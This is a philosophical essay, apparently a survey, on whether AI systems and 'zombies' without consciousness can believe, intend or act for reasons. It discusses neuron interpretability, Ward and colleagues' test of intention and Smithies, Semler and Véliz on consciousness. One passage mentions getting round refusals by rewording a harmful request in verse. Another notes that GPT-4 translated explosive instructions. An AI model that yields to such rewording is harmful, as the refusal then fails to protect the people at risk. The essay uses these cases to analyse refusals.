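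1. Choose a set of situations in which someone could use the network, such as a collection of images with their correct labels.
2. Record the neuron's activation in each situation. The resulting list of numbers is the neuron's *reasons vector*.
3. Give each situation a starting probability. Then multiply each probability by e raised to the power of the activation, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
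4. Compare the odds of the claim before and after this update. Half the natural logarithm of the ratio is the strength with which the neuron speaks for the claim:

strength = ½ log (odds after / odds before)

Suppose there are four images, each with a starting probability of ¼. Two show a 3 and give the neuron activations of 2 and 1. The other two show an 8 and give it activations of 0 and −1. The 3s receive a total weight of e² + e ≈ 10.11, and the 8s receive 1 + e⁻¹ ≈ 1.37. The odds that an image shows a 3 rise from 1 to about 7.39, which is a probability of 0.88. Half the logarithm of 7.39 is 1, so the neuron counts as a reason of strength 1 for "this is a 3" and against "this is an 8". To interpret a group of neurons, Hornischer and Leitgeb add their vectors, on the idea that reasons combine rather like physical forces.

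They tested the method on LeNet, a classic network for recognising handwritten digits, which they trained to over 99% accuracy. Using 1,024 test images, they found that neurons in the early layers mostly counted weakly for or against a digit, and that neurons in later layers counted more strongly. They then tested whether changing some activations would change the output. For images of a given digit, they took the 20 neurons in a hidden layer that counted most strongly against that digit and pushed their activations far in the opposite direction. The network stopped recognising the digit every time, except when the digit was 1. It was harder to make the network classify an image as a particular wrong digit. Changing the 20 neurons that counted most strongly for the target digit worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits.

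These interventions matter because a neuron could carry information about a digit without affecting the answer, just as Tariq could be aware of his inheritance without being moved by it. The experiment shows that the neurons do affect the answer. But the researchers, not the network, choose the situations, the starting probabilities and the claims. By the same method, the electrical signal in a smoke detector's sensor counts as strong evidence for "there is smoke", and raising the signal artificially sets off the alarm. The method identifies internal states that are evidence for something and that affect the output. A network that acts for reasons presumably has such states, but many devices that don't act for reasons have them too.

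### What if the outcome were guaranteed?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines which outcomes an agent acts to bring about. In the simplest version of the definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they will grow, and she would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

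Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurance pays £10,000 and he values the garage at £3,000, so the fire leaves him £7,000 better off. If he were guaranteed the money without a fire, doing nothing would gain him £10,000, which is at least as good as burning down the garage, so he intended to get the money. If the car were guaranteed to be destroyed without a fire, doing nothing would still gain him nothing, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knew that he would.

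People often have several reasons for an action, none of which would be enough alone. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, to look generous to her friends and to pay less tax. Suppose each benefit is worth 7 to her and the donation costs 10, so giving is worth 21 − 10 = 11. Keeping the money would be worth only 7 if she were guaranteed one of the benefits anyway, but 14 if she were guaranteed two. Under the definition, an outcome is therefore intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative at least as good, and no smaller part of the set would be enough. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three. Donors also receive a newsletter, but adding it to a pair makes no difference, so she doesn't intend to receive it.

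In the full version, the agent chooses a *policy*, a rule that says what to do given what it observes. The central condition is

EU(policy) ≤ EU(alternative policy, with the outcomes in Y fixed)

where EU is expected utility, the average value of the results weighted by their probability. Y is the smallest set of outcomes that satisfies the condition, each fixed at the value that the actual policy would have produced. The agent's own beliefs determine what it expects. This matters in a well-known case about Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He becomes so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis didn't know that the pedestrian was his uncle, so he didn't intend to kill him in that way.

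Louis's ignorance explains this verdict, but the climber knows that loosening his grip will rid him of the weight. If holding on had also been guaranteed to rid him of it, holding on would have been at least as good. So if we treat the loosening as something he chose, the definition counts it as intended. To avoid this result, we have to decide beforehand that slipping fingers aren't a choice, and deviant causal chains make it hard to explain why they aren't.

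Since we usually can't inspect a system's beliefs, Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test, which is to guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. They prove that the test agrees with the definition based on beliefs if the system always chooses the best policy, whatever changes in its environment, and switches policy only to gain something. They applied the test to programs that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of one such program, it still went to the far right, so getting the coin wasn't enough by itself to explain its behaviour. A program trained with coins in many different places did change course, and so passed the test for intending to get the coin.

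The test is harder to run on language models, because usually the only way to "guarantee" an outcome is to write that it has happened. Someone who feared a heart attack asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the person added to the message that an ambulance was on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 intended an ambulance to be on its way. But they also report that GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, and refused to translate them when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text *in order to* teach the user to make explosives. It more likely refused the second request because the extra sentence made the subject of the text more obvious.

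A thermostat also passes the behavioural test, since it turns the boiler off if we guarantee that the room stays warm. Ward and colleagues accept that the test covers a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent. The smoke detector fails because it keeps sounding even if everyone is already awake and outside. So the test identifies systems that pursue an outcome flexibly, which many devices don't do. But a defender of the taking condition will say the test leaves out the agent's view of why the outcome is worth pursuing.

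### Does optimisation rule out responding to norms?

According to *Agency and Architectural Limits*, no amount of evidence of this kind could show that norms guide a language model trained on human ratings, because the way it works makes this impossible. The argument is as follows:

1. A system that norms govern must treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no gain elsewhere makes up for crossing them.
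2. It must also have an alarm that stops it when it is about to cross such a boundary, and the alarm must not work by comparing expected rewards.
3. Training on ratings turns accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into a single number, the reward. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction.
4. The system always continues towards the highest-scoring output. When it refuses a request, refusing has simply scored higher than complying.
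5. So it meets neither condition.

When instruments contradict each other in a storm, an autopilot keeps calculating the best course from meaningless readings, whereas a human pilot recognises that it would be wrong to carry on and stops. On this argument, a safety filter that blocks forbidden outputs doesn't make a system act for a reason, because it controls the system from outside.

The argument depends on treating a description of how developers trained a model as a description of what the model does. Millière and Buckner call a closely related mistake the "redescription fallacy", which is inferring that a model does nothing but predict tokens because it learned by predicting the next one. The same caution applies to reward, which shaped the network's numbers during training. An ordinary language model doesn't calculate a reward when it answers a question, and the token the software picks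 often isn't the most probable one.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* claims that maximising an objective determines every step such a system takes, even after training. This could mean that the system compares the expected rewards of its options and picks the best, but most language models don't do this. Or it could mean only that we can describe its behaviour as maximising *some* quantity. With enough ingenuity, we can describe the pilot's behaviour that way too, and nobody would conclude that norms don't govern pilots.

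The first condition is also too strict. Most normative reasons, like the nuisance of carrying an umbrella, can be outweighed, and responding to them means weighing them against other reasons. Even where a norm ought to be absolute, people give way under pressure. A juror who would take a bribe of ten million pounds, but refuses every smaller one because taking bribes is wrong, is still responding to a norm, though less firmly than we would like.

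*Agency and Architectural Limits* also says that observation can establish that a system lacks the required alarm but never that it has one, so failures count against the system and successes can't count in its favour. One kind of failure it mentions does deserve attention. People can often get round a model's refusals by rewording a harmful request. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent but complies when the request is in verse, the danger probably didn't guide the refusal. If it refuses however people phrase the request, and helps when the danger is absent, its refusals have the sensitivity that the climber's trembling fingers lacked. Models may differ, so each would have to be tested.

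## Whether justified belief requires conscious experience

Declan Smithies thinks accounts of inference that ignore felt experience leave out something essential. In *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019), he argues that phenomenal consciousness is the source of all *epistemic justification*, which is what makes a belief reasonable to hold, and that a zombie therefore has no reason to believe anything.

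A zombie version of the woman with the umbrella would hear the forecast, go into a state that represents rain as coming, and pick up an umbrella. Smithies agrees that the zombie's unconscious representations and motives can explain this behaviour. But in a passage that Howell quotes in his 2020 review of *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness*, Smithies denies that we can show the behaviour to be "rational in light of the zombie's own reason for belief or action".

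Some philosophers go further and say that a being without consciousness could not represent anything. Smithies (2012), in *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, rejects this on empirical grounds. In the Titchener illusion, people misjudge the size of a coin by eye, but when they reach for it, they open their fingers to the right width. The psychologists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale explain this by distinguishing two visual streams, one that consciously recognises objects and one that unconsciously guides movement. The stream that guides the hand represents the coin's size correctly, although the person's experience does not. So Smithies allows that zombies have representations. He calls the ones that resemble beliefs "z-liefs", and says they are neither reasonable nor unreasonable.

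### Beliefs and rules of grammar

Smithies's main argument starts from a contrast between beliefs and another kind of mental state that ordinary people have. Fluent English speakers know at once that "he" can't refer to John in "He thinks John is late" but can in "John thinks he is late". Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition explain such abilities by rules that speakers represent unconsciously and usually can't state. The philosopher Stephen Stich called states of this kind *subdoxastic*, because they help to cause beliefs without being beliefs themselves.

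Suppose a linguist named Ines adopts a mistaken theory and believes that one of these rules is false, although her own brain uses it. She is wrong, but she isn't irrational. If she had *believed* both the rule and its denial, she would have been. From this contrast, Smithies argues in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* roughly as follows:

1. Beliefs answer to norms of rationality, such as consistency.
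2. Subdoxastic states do not.
3. This can't be a brute fact, so some non-normative difference between the two kinds of state must explain it.
4. The only adequate explanation is that the contents of beliefs are accessible to phenomenal consciousness and those of subdoxastic states are not.
5. Nothing in a zombie is accessible to phenomenal consciousness.
6. So a zombie has no beliefs, and norms of rationality don't apply to its states.

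The word "accessible" matters here because a belief need not feel like anything. During dreamless sleep, you still believe that Paris is in France. Smithies holds that to believe something is to be disposed to judge it true when you consider the question, and that a judgment is a conscious experience. Malmgren, in *Beliefs as Dispositions to Make Judgments*, describes these dispositions as "one-track" because all they do is cause conscious judgments.

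This account of belief has some surprising consequences. Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the ground who take a deep interest in the local weather but aren't disposed to behave in any way. On Smithies's account, they can have beliefs about the weather. An example from Christopher Peacocke is more awkward for the account. An academic sincerely judges that foreign degrees are as good as domestic ones, but votes against candidates who have them. Many people would say that her votes show what she really believes. Smithies replies that she may have inconsistent beliefs, and judge differently when she is in the pub. If she never makes the other judgment, he thinks she doesn't believe that foreign degrees are worse, and that the fault lies in what she does. This is hard to accept if the prejudice also affects her reasoning. If she keeps concluding that candidates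 with foreign degrees will need extra training, for example, her thinking seems unreasonable as well as her votes.

The first two premises of Smithies's argument are fairly safe. He grants that a subdoxastic process can go wrong, as when the visual system computes the wrong shape, but it would be odd to call the visual system unreasonable. The third premise is also plausible, and most of the disagreement is about the fourth.

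### Inferential integration

Stich offered a different explanation in 1978. He thought beliefs are *inferentially integrated*, meaning that they readily combine with one another to produce new beliefs, while subdoxastic states are largely isolated from beliefs. Suppose Ines believes that if a certain rule is correct, then Chomsky is badly mistaken. Her language system uses that rule, but she doesn't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, though she probably would if she came to believe that the rule is correct.

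Norms of consistency plausibly apply to states that serve together as premises. If integration is enough for belief, a zombie has beliefs, because its states combine just as ours do. Stich also held that beliefs are accessible to consciousness, but he didn't argue that accessibility and integration always occur together. Smithies therefore imagines two cases in which a state has one without the other. In both, Ines believes that if the rule is correct, Chomsky is mistaken.

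- In the first case, she is disposed to judge consciously that the rule is correct, but not to infer that Chomsky is mistaken. This seems irrational, because she is committed to the conclusion. Smithies concludes that she believes the rule, even though the belief is not integrated with her others.
- In the second case, her unconscious representation of the rule leads her to infer that Chomsky is mistaken, but she is not disposed to judge that the rule is correct. This also seems irrational, because from her point of view she has only the "if" and no grounds for the "then". Smithies concludes that she does not believe the rule, even though the representation is integrated with her beliefs.

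The first case is a real problem for Stich. The second supports Smithies less than it seems to, because nothing comes to mind when someone asks Ines whether the rule is correct, whereas a zombie asked whether it will rain says yes and mentions the forecast. The second case removes both the felt judgment and access consciousness, and either loss could explain why Ines seems irrational.

A functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do, can therefore say that access explains the difference between beliefs and subdoxastic states. A state is a belief, on this view, if its content is available for reasoning, guiding action and answering the question of whether it is true. The functionalist then agrees with Smithies about both cases. To show that feeling matters as well, Smithies needs a case with full access and no feeling. The zombie is such a case, but he and the functionalist already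 disagree about whether a zombie has beliefs.

Smithies has a further argument, which starts from the view that a belief is rational, roughly, if it would survive ideal critical reflection. People reflect by introspecting and reasoning, so a state can help make a belief rational only if they can introspect it. He then claims that people can introspect only states that are conscious or suitably related to consciousness. A functionalist can accept the rest but reject this last claim, because a zombie also monitors its own states, reports them, and changes its mind when it finds a mistake. If Smithies denies that this is introspection, he has to explain what conscious experience adds to it.

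David Chalmers once suggested that "pseudobelief", which is belief without any phenomenal component, could explain most of what belief explains. Smithies accepts that the word "belief" is unimportant, but he thinks there is a substantive question about which states can play a rational role. If pseudobeliefs can make a conclusion reasonable, then a zombie has reasons, whether or not we call its states beliefs.

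### The argument from blindsight

Smithies also argues that unconscious *perception* can't justify beliefs, and his main example is blindsight, in which people guess correctly about things they say they can't see. Miyazono, in *Book Symposium* (2021), sets out the argument in four steps:

1. People with blindsight are not disposed to form beliefs directly, without inference, from their unconscious visual information. They withhold belief.
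2. This doesn't make them less than fully rational.
3. If the information did justify beliefs directly, withholding belief *would* make them less than fully rational.
4. So the information does not justify beliefs directly.

Miyazono objects that the first two steps are about real patients and the third is about imaginary ones. A real patient may think, "I can't see anything there, so my hunches are worthless." That thought could cancel a justification that the visual information would otherwise have given, much as learning that a clock is unreliable undermines a belief based on it. To avoid this, Smithies stipulates that the patients have no opinions about their own reliability. But without the discouraging thought, they might believe that there is an X rather than withhold belief.

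Researchers also dispute whether real blindsight patients see unconsciously. Phillips argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that they do not. Miyazono thinks this matters less, because people who withhold belief when their conscious vision is faint are unlikely to be more willing to believe when they have no conscious vision.

In his review, *Consciousness and its place in epistemology*, Jacob Berger suggests rejecting the second step. The patients might be irrational through no fault of their own, because their unconscious perception justifies unconscious beliefs that conflict with their conscious ones. Smithies answers that blindsight is a defect of vision, not of thought. He would also deny that a patient could have beliefs cut off from conscious judgment in this way.

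A *reliabilist* thinks that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the process is conscious. This seems to explain how a patient who has learned that his guesses are usually right can know that there is an X. Smithies agrees that the patient can know this, but thinks he does so by inference. He notices that he is inclined to guess "X", remembers that his guesses are reliable, and concludes that there is probably an X. On this account, the patient's belief is justified by introspection and his track record, and the unconscious perception adds no justification.

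Block's imagined "super-blindsighter" makes no such inference, and a reliabilist will say his belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable. Smithies compares people with blindsight to clairvoyants. Suppose a woman is suddenly certain that the prime minister is in Leeds. She is always right about such things, but she has no evidence that she is. Most people would call her belief unreasonable, even though it comes from a reliable process. Enya, the evil demon's victim, raises the opposite problem for reliabilism, because she seems as rational as Norma although her perception is thoroughly unreliable.

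These are serious objections to reliabilism, but someone who thinks zombies can have justified beliefs doesn't have to be a reliabilist. Howell points out that a zombie, unlike someone with blindsight, doesn't guess. It says that a cup is on the table because it is in a state that represents the cup as being there. Smithies thinks that conscious perception justifies beliefs because of its *presentational force*. When you see a red cube, the cube itself seems to be present to you, as it does not when you merely imagine one. Howell replies that a zombie must have something that plays the same role, since perceiving and imagining affect its behaviour differently, and asks why that couldn't justify its beliefs.

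Howell shares the intuition that he would be "flying epistemically blind" without consciousness, but he doesn't trust it. He suspects that when we try to imagine a creature without experience, we also take away the functions that experience performs in us, and so imagine something much more limited than a zombie. This is a good reason to be careful about arguments from blindsight, since people with blindsight have lost some of those functions.

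### Abominable conjunctions

Another of Smithies's arguments concerns statements that he calls abominable conjunctions. Suppose an unconscious state gave you justification to believe that there is an X in front of you. You couldn't find this state by introspection, so it would not also justify you in believing that you had it. You might then have justification to believe one of these:

- There is an X, and I don't have justification to believe that there is.
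- There is an X, and it's an open question whether I have justification to believe that there is.

Smithies thinks that nobody can ever have justification to believe such things, so unconscious states of this kind can't justify beliefs about the world.

The second conjunction doesn't seem so odd. Someone might say, "The battle was in 1415, but I can't remember where I read that, so I'm not sure whether I have good grounds for thinking so." The first is odder, but some philosophers defend beliefs like it in cases where people have misleading evidence about their own reasoning. Suppose a pilot correctly works out that she has enough fuel, and then learns that thin air has probably impaired her judgment. Her calculation supports the conclusion that she has enough fuel, but what she has learned suggests that it doesn't. Smithies denies that people can have misleading evidence about what their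 evidence supports.

Smithies, however, thinks that an ordinary reasoner in the pilot's position should become less confident, whereas an ideal reasoner could remain certain. In *Comments on Smithies* (2022), Raleigh imagines a ray that repeatedly makes someone ideally rational for a few minutes without her noticing any change. What she ought to believe would then keep changing, and she couldn't tell when. This is awkward for Smithies, because he also holds that reflection always puts us in a position to know what we have justification to believe.

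Even if nobody can be justified in believing an abominable conjunction, this shows only that a thinker must be able to detect whatever justifies its beliefs, not that it must feel anything. A zombie with good self-monitoring would register both that there is an X and that it has grounds for thinking so, and Howell expects that an ideal zombie would avoid these conjunctions as well as we do. Critics of Smithies accept one half of his view without the other. Smithies (2023) reports in *Replies to Feldman, Greco, and Malmgren* that Daniel Greco agrees with him that we have this kind of access to what our evidence supports, but denies that evidence consists of conscious experience. Richard Feldman accepts that claim about evidence, but not Smithies's version of the claim about access.

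### Zombie juries and lifelong zombies

Raleigh also has three objections specific to zombies. One is that Smithies's reason for believing in unconscious representation, that psychology can't do without it, also supports zombie rationality. In a world of zombies, lawyers would make better and worse arguments, juries would weigh testimony, and some scientists would use their evidence more skilfully than others. Economists would find rational choice theory as useful as ours do. Someone could call all this "rationality\*" instead of rationality, but Raleigh thinks they should then say that zombies have only "representation\*" too.

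Smithies's remarks about explaining a zombie's behaviour suggest an answer to Raleigh. To predict what a zombie will do, we need to know what its states represent, what they motivate and how they interact. We may find it convenient to assume that it acts as a rational person would, but biologists apply game theory to plants without thinking that plants are rational. This weakens the comparison with representation, but it doesn't fully answer Raleigh. If one zombie scientist succeeds where another fails because she gave more weight to the better-controlled experiment, it is hard to describe the difference without saying she used her evidence well.

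Raleigh's next objection is about *basing*, the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. Suppose Leon has toothache and believes that he is in pain. The felt pain should be his reason. But a zombie physically identical to Leon would also come to "believe" that it was in pain, through the same physical causes. The feeling then seems to make no difference to how Leon forms his belief, so it is hard to see how he could base the belief on it. Raleigh notes that Chalmers avoids the problem by saying basing need not be causal, because the pain is *part of* the belief or because Leon is directly acquainted with the pain. Raleigh finds this somewhat obscure.

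Smithies can also avoid this objection because, in *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, he asks only whether we can coherently conceive of a zombie with beliefs, and leaves open whether zombies are possible in any stronger sense. If they are conceivable but not really possible, Leon's pain may well be among the physical causes of his belief. The objection is much more serious for philosophers who think an exact physical duplicate of Leon really could exist without consciousness.

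The last of the three appears in Raleigh's contribution to *Book Symposium*. Raleigh imagines a creature that would become conscious in certain circumstances, which never arise. It never has any experiences, but it is disposed to make conscious judgments. Smithies defines beliefs by such dispositions, which raises the question of whether this lifelong zombie has beliefs.

Smithies could say that Raleigh's creature has reasons because it has the capacity for consciousness. The abstract of *The mental lives of zombies* defines a zombie as a creature without that capacity. But this makes the view less attractive. Two creatures could live identical lives without any experience, and one would have reasons throughout while the other had none, only because the first had a capacity for consciousness that it never used.

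### What follows for a language model

Smithies discusses one machine, Block's example of the android Commander Data from *Star Trek*. Block supposes that Data has a silicon brain but is functionally like us, at least in the ways everyday psychology describes. Block thinks we don't know whether Data is conscious and have no idea how to find out. But he says Data thinks, because Data's states play the right causal role. If Smithies is right, we can't be any more confident that Data thinks than that he is conscious.

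A language model, likewise, might have beliefs if it is conscious. If it isn't, it has at most something like z-liefs, which represent the world and influence its answers without being reasonable or unreasonable. Suppose a model writes that a bridge is closed and, a few lines later, plans a route across it. On Smithies's view, if the model isn't conscious, this is a malfunction, not irrationality, just as it isn't irrational when the visual system that guides the hand registers a different size for a coin than the person sees. People could still have good reason to rely on the model. Like the patient who has learned that his guesses are usually right, they could infer from its record that its answer is probably correct.

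If access is enough for belief, whether a model believes something depends on how it is organised, and we can judge that without knowing whether it is conscious. When a user pastes in a notice that a bridge is closed, the model might use that information only to suggest the next route, or it might also use it to estimate a delivery time, draft a complaint to the council and correct something it said earlier. The more widely it can use the information, the stronger the case that it believes the bridge is closed.

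A model could also have many states that fail this test. It may follow a rule of grammar perfectly but describe the rule wrongly when asked, as Ines does. Researchers can detect information about truth in a model's internal activity, but that information may not be available to the model when it answers. If it isn't, the information is more like the rule in Ines's language system than like one of her beliefs.

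## Whether acting for reasons requires conscious experience

Suppose a woman tells a zombie that it is standing on her foot and that this hurts, and it steps back. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, doubts that her pain was the zombie's reason for moving, because the zombie has never felt pain. Smithies would add that the zombie doesn't even believe she is in pain. Even if Smithies is wrong about belief, it might still be true that acting for a reason requires feeling its force.

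Most of this debate is about *moral agents*, which are roughly beings that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what they do. Moral reasons are a hard case for a being without experience because so many of them involve suffering. If a zombie can act for moral reasons, it can surely act for everyday ones, such as the fact that its bus is leaving. But a zombie that couldn't act for moral reasons, because it couldn't understand pain, might still run to catch the bus.

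### Belief, desire and intention without feeling

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a robot without phenomenal consciousness could, at least in principle, be a moral agent. In her view, moral agency requires action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding, and each of these can exist without phenomenal consciousness. It also requires access consciousness, which a philosophical zombie has despite lacking phenomenal consciousness.

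Semler starts from a causal theory of action like Davidson's and asks whether the beliefs, desires and intentions that cause an action have to be felt. For example, Kaitlyn's belief that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, even when it leads her to take her passport to Zurich. The most popular theories of belief define beliefs without reference to experience, in terms of inner representations, patterns of behaviour, or causal relations between mental states, perception and behaviour.

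Desire is less straightforward, because wanting something often feels like something. But Thea can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without any feeling of wanting it, and the same may be true of her further desire to share what she knows. Many philosophers define desire by its role in combining with beliefs to produce action. Others define it partly by pleasure, but pleasure seems to be an effect of getting what one wants, not part of wanting it. As for intention, Ambre's arm may feel heavy when she raises it, but her intention to raise it doesn't feel like anything.

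These examples show that particular beliefs, desires and intentions can lack a feel, but they don't show that a being with no experience at all could have them, since Kaitlyn, Thea and Ambre are all conscious. On Smithies's view, Kaitlyn's belief depends on her disposition to make conscious judgments. Someone could likewise argue that Thea's desire depends on her disposition to have certain feelings, such as annoyance if every marker had dried up. Semler's appeal to theories of belief is better evidence because those theories could apply to a being that never feels anything. However, it will persuade only people who accept one of those theories.

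### Responding to moral reasons

Semler treats having a concept as being able to use it well. On this view, a robot would not know what pain feels like, but it could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Raffaele Rodogno objects that nobody can fully grasp "morally wrong" without moral emotions, just as a blind woman with a device that identifies colours by their light frequencies could not grasp why some colours are calming. Semler replies that the woman could learn that blue calms people, and even why it does, and that it is implausible to say she has no concept of colour.

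According to Semler, responsiveness to moral reasons has three parts. One is noticing which features of a situation matter morally. People often do this through feeling, as when a scream distresses them, but they can also recognise a rights violation from a written description without feeling anything.

The agent must also recognise those features as reasons. Aleks can walk home by a short path, where he will injure a bystander, or a longer one, where nobody gets hurt. If he notices that the bystander would be injured but doesn't count this against the short path, he fails to recognise a moral reason. Semler thinks he can count it without any special feeling, as long as the information features as a reason when he compares his options. "Features as a reason" needs explaining, but accounts of guidance such as Broome's explain it without mentioning experience.

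Finally, the agent must be able to change its decision when the reasons change. For example, someone dividing money between two people should divide it differently after learning that one has stolen from the other.

Semler also argues more directly that an unconscious agent can act for moral reasons. If it wants to chat and believes that its friend is calling, it can pick up the phone for that reason. So if it wants to do what is right and believes that helping a stranger is right, it can help for a moral reason. This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that only *moral* reasons require experience. But it won't persuade someone who denies that the agent has desires, because they will also deny that it picks up the phone for a reason.

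Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, ties moral agency to accountability for one's behaviour and, as Semler reports, claims that deliberation and understanding both require consciousness. Some deliberation seems conscious, as when someone agonises over two job offers, but people also go to bed undecided and wake up knowing which job to take. If "deliberation" means conscious weighing, then by definition these people did not deliberate in their sleep, and a zombie never deliberates. The sleepers may still have responded to reasons, if a higher salary or a shorter commute would have changed their answer.

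Moral understanding is the hardest part of Semler's case. She borrows a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, including following an explanation of why something is wrong, giving one in your own words, and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. None of these abilities seems to require feeling. Semler also thinks experience helps less than people suppose. Mel has been sad, but it doesn't follow that she understands depression. Nobody knows what it is like for an octopus to suffer, yet many people understand why it would be wrong to hurt one.

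Véliz agrees that nobody needs to have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. But she thinks an agent must have felt *some* pleasure and pain to understand what it is to harm anyone. All the people in Semler's examples have felt both, and Semler admits that this makes her conclusion partly speculative. She also asks why a small amount of experience should matter so much if we can learn so little from it about depression or octopuses.

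A reason that someone learns about from others is still a reason. A colour-blind cook who asks a friend which tomatoes are red can then choose those tomatoes because they are red. Similarly, people learn from their own pain that pain is bad, whereas a zombie would have to learn this from people. The zombie might still step off a woman's foot because it was hurting her, even though it understood her pain less well than we do.

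### Having to feel the pull

Véliz thinks an agent must be able to feel in order to understand reasons and be moved by them. For her, a reason is something that matters to an agent. A robot might offer to carry someone's shopping, but it would be following an instruction, because it has no desires and no idea what tired arms feel like. Its "values" would be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. She holds that an agent can change what it does in response to reasons only if it can feel their pull, and that we can only reprogram an algorithm, not persuade it.

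This describes a program with a fixed goal better than it describes a language model. If a user tells a model that a bridge has reopened, it may recommend a different route without anyone reprogramming it. Véliz could reply that the model still has the basic aim of giving good directions, and that no argument could make it give that up. But being unable to give up a basic aim is different from lacking feeling. A zombie soldier, who feels nothing but does whatever a human would do, could become a pacifist after hearing an argument. Véliz recognises that zombies *appear* to respond to reasons, so her case against them depends on the claim that without feeling their goals are not really their own.

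Véliz cites psychopaths as evidence. They can be highly intelligent and can report what other people consider wrong, but they lack guilt and remorse, and she thinks this makes them unable to appreciate morality. Semler answers that psychopaths may understand morality and not care enough to act on it, or may have other problems governing themselves. They also feel pleasure and pain, so they can't show what a being without any feeling would be like.

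Semler accepts that feelings motivate people strongly, but denies that moral motivation requires them. If it did, she argues, something close to psychological egoism would be true. One version of that view says that people always act to maximize their own pleasure. Most philosophers reject this, because people sometimes help others because it is right, regardless of how it makes them feel. An unconscious agent could also want others to do well. It might even have more desires about others than about itself, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying desires about itself.

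The comparison with egoism is a little unfair to Véliz. A father who runs into the road after his child isn't trying to make himself feel better, but fear may be what makes him run. So feelings could be necessary for motivation without being what people aim at. Semler's better reply is that an unconscious agent would simply need something else to motivate it. A zombie father has something like this, since he also runs after his child.

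But an agent can be moved to act without having a reason to. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off, though he doesn't enjoy it and sees nothing good in it. In one sense he wants the radios to be on, but this desire only explains what he does and doesn't make it sensible. If desires are merely states that produce action, as Semler's favoured account holds, it is unclear why they should give an agent any better reasons than this man has.

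In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) discusses two explanations of what the man who turns on radios is missing. Quinn thinks the man doesn't believe there is anything good about turning on radios. Smithies thinks he isn't disposed to have feelings of desire. Mogensen thinks that either a belief about what is good or a feeling would make the man's behaviour intelligible. On his view, Artemis, an imaginary agent who may be an alien or a robot, could have motivating reasons without pleasure, pain or emotion, as long as she judges some things to be worth doing. Smithies objects that such judgments need justification. Mogensen replies that we can require them to be justified, and that perception, intuition or testimony might justify them.

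If he is right, Semler's helper has a stronger claim to act for reasons than the man with the radios, because it believes that helping the stranger is right. Mogensen treats whether an agent like Artemis could lack experience altogether as a separate question. He discusses "Vulcans", whom David Chalmers imagines as conscious beings with intellectual and moral goals but no pleasure, pain or emotion. If a Vulcan can act for moral reasons, Véliz is wrong to require the capacity for pleasure and pain. But acting for a reason might still require some other kind of conscious experience.

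### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery. He believes he is stealing from Jim's owner and that stealing is wrong, but he does it anyway, and many readers admire him for it. If he deserves credit, he must have responded to a moral reason without believing that it was one. Coetsee argues in *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* that Huck did this through *experience*. On this view, Huck experienced something about Jim, perhaps that Jim was as much a person as he was, and it felt to him as if this counted in favor of helping.

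Coetsee compares Huck to a young jazz pianist who knows no musical theory. She hears a G-seventh chord as directing her towards a C-major-seventh, so she plays the second chord. Huck feels that something with authority calls on him to act, which is different from a compulsion, such as a claustrophobic person's feeling of being pushed through a door. A moral reason also feels independent of his wishes. You lose your reason to take the car to the mechanic today if you no longer want to go for a long drive tomorrow, but a lonely neighbour seems to call for your company whatever you want.

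Coetsee argues that we can't explain this only by what Huck is disposed to do, without mentioning experience. She imagines two characters, Juliet and Silas, who see their cousin Tybalt punch a man, Benvolio, and try to stop him. Juliet can say only that she can't bear to see people in pain, but she seems to appreciate the pain as a moral reason. Silas is a psychopath who feels itchy when other people are in pain, until the pain stops. Coetsee stipulates that his state plays the same causal role as Juliet's, so he is just as quick to help and just as ready to punish Tybalt. But he doesn't appreciate Benvolio's pain as a moral reason, so a state's causal role can't be enough for that kind of appreciation.

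It is doubtful that Silas could be so similar to Juliet. Someone who only wants to relieve an itch would accept a cream that stopped the itching but left Benvolio in pain, whereas Juliet would refuse it. If Silas also refuses the cream and lies awake worrying about Benvolio's eye, the itch seems like an odd accompaniment to real concern. So either his dispositions differ from Juliet's, or it is much less obvious that he is missing the reason.

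Silas's itch also gives him a rival motive, which a zombie doesn't have. A zombie Huck would help Jim against its own moral beliefs and would not take the same risks for a sack of flour, so it is hard to name anything other than Jim's need that guides it. Nomy Arpaly thinks, roughly, that Huck deserves credit because he cares, for its own sake, about what in fact makes helping Jim right, whether or not he sees it as a moral reason. Her account would probably give the zombie credit too, if it can have desires. Coetsee objects that Silas could be preoccupied with stopping pain the way someone might be obsessed with popping purple balloons. But this obsession seems defective partly because it is cut off from everything else a person who cared about Benvolio would do.

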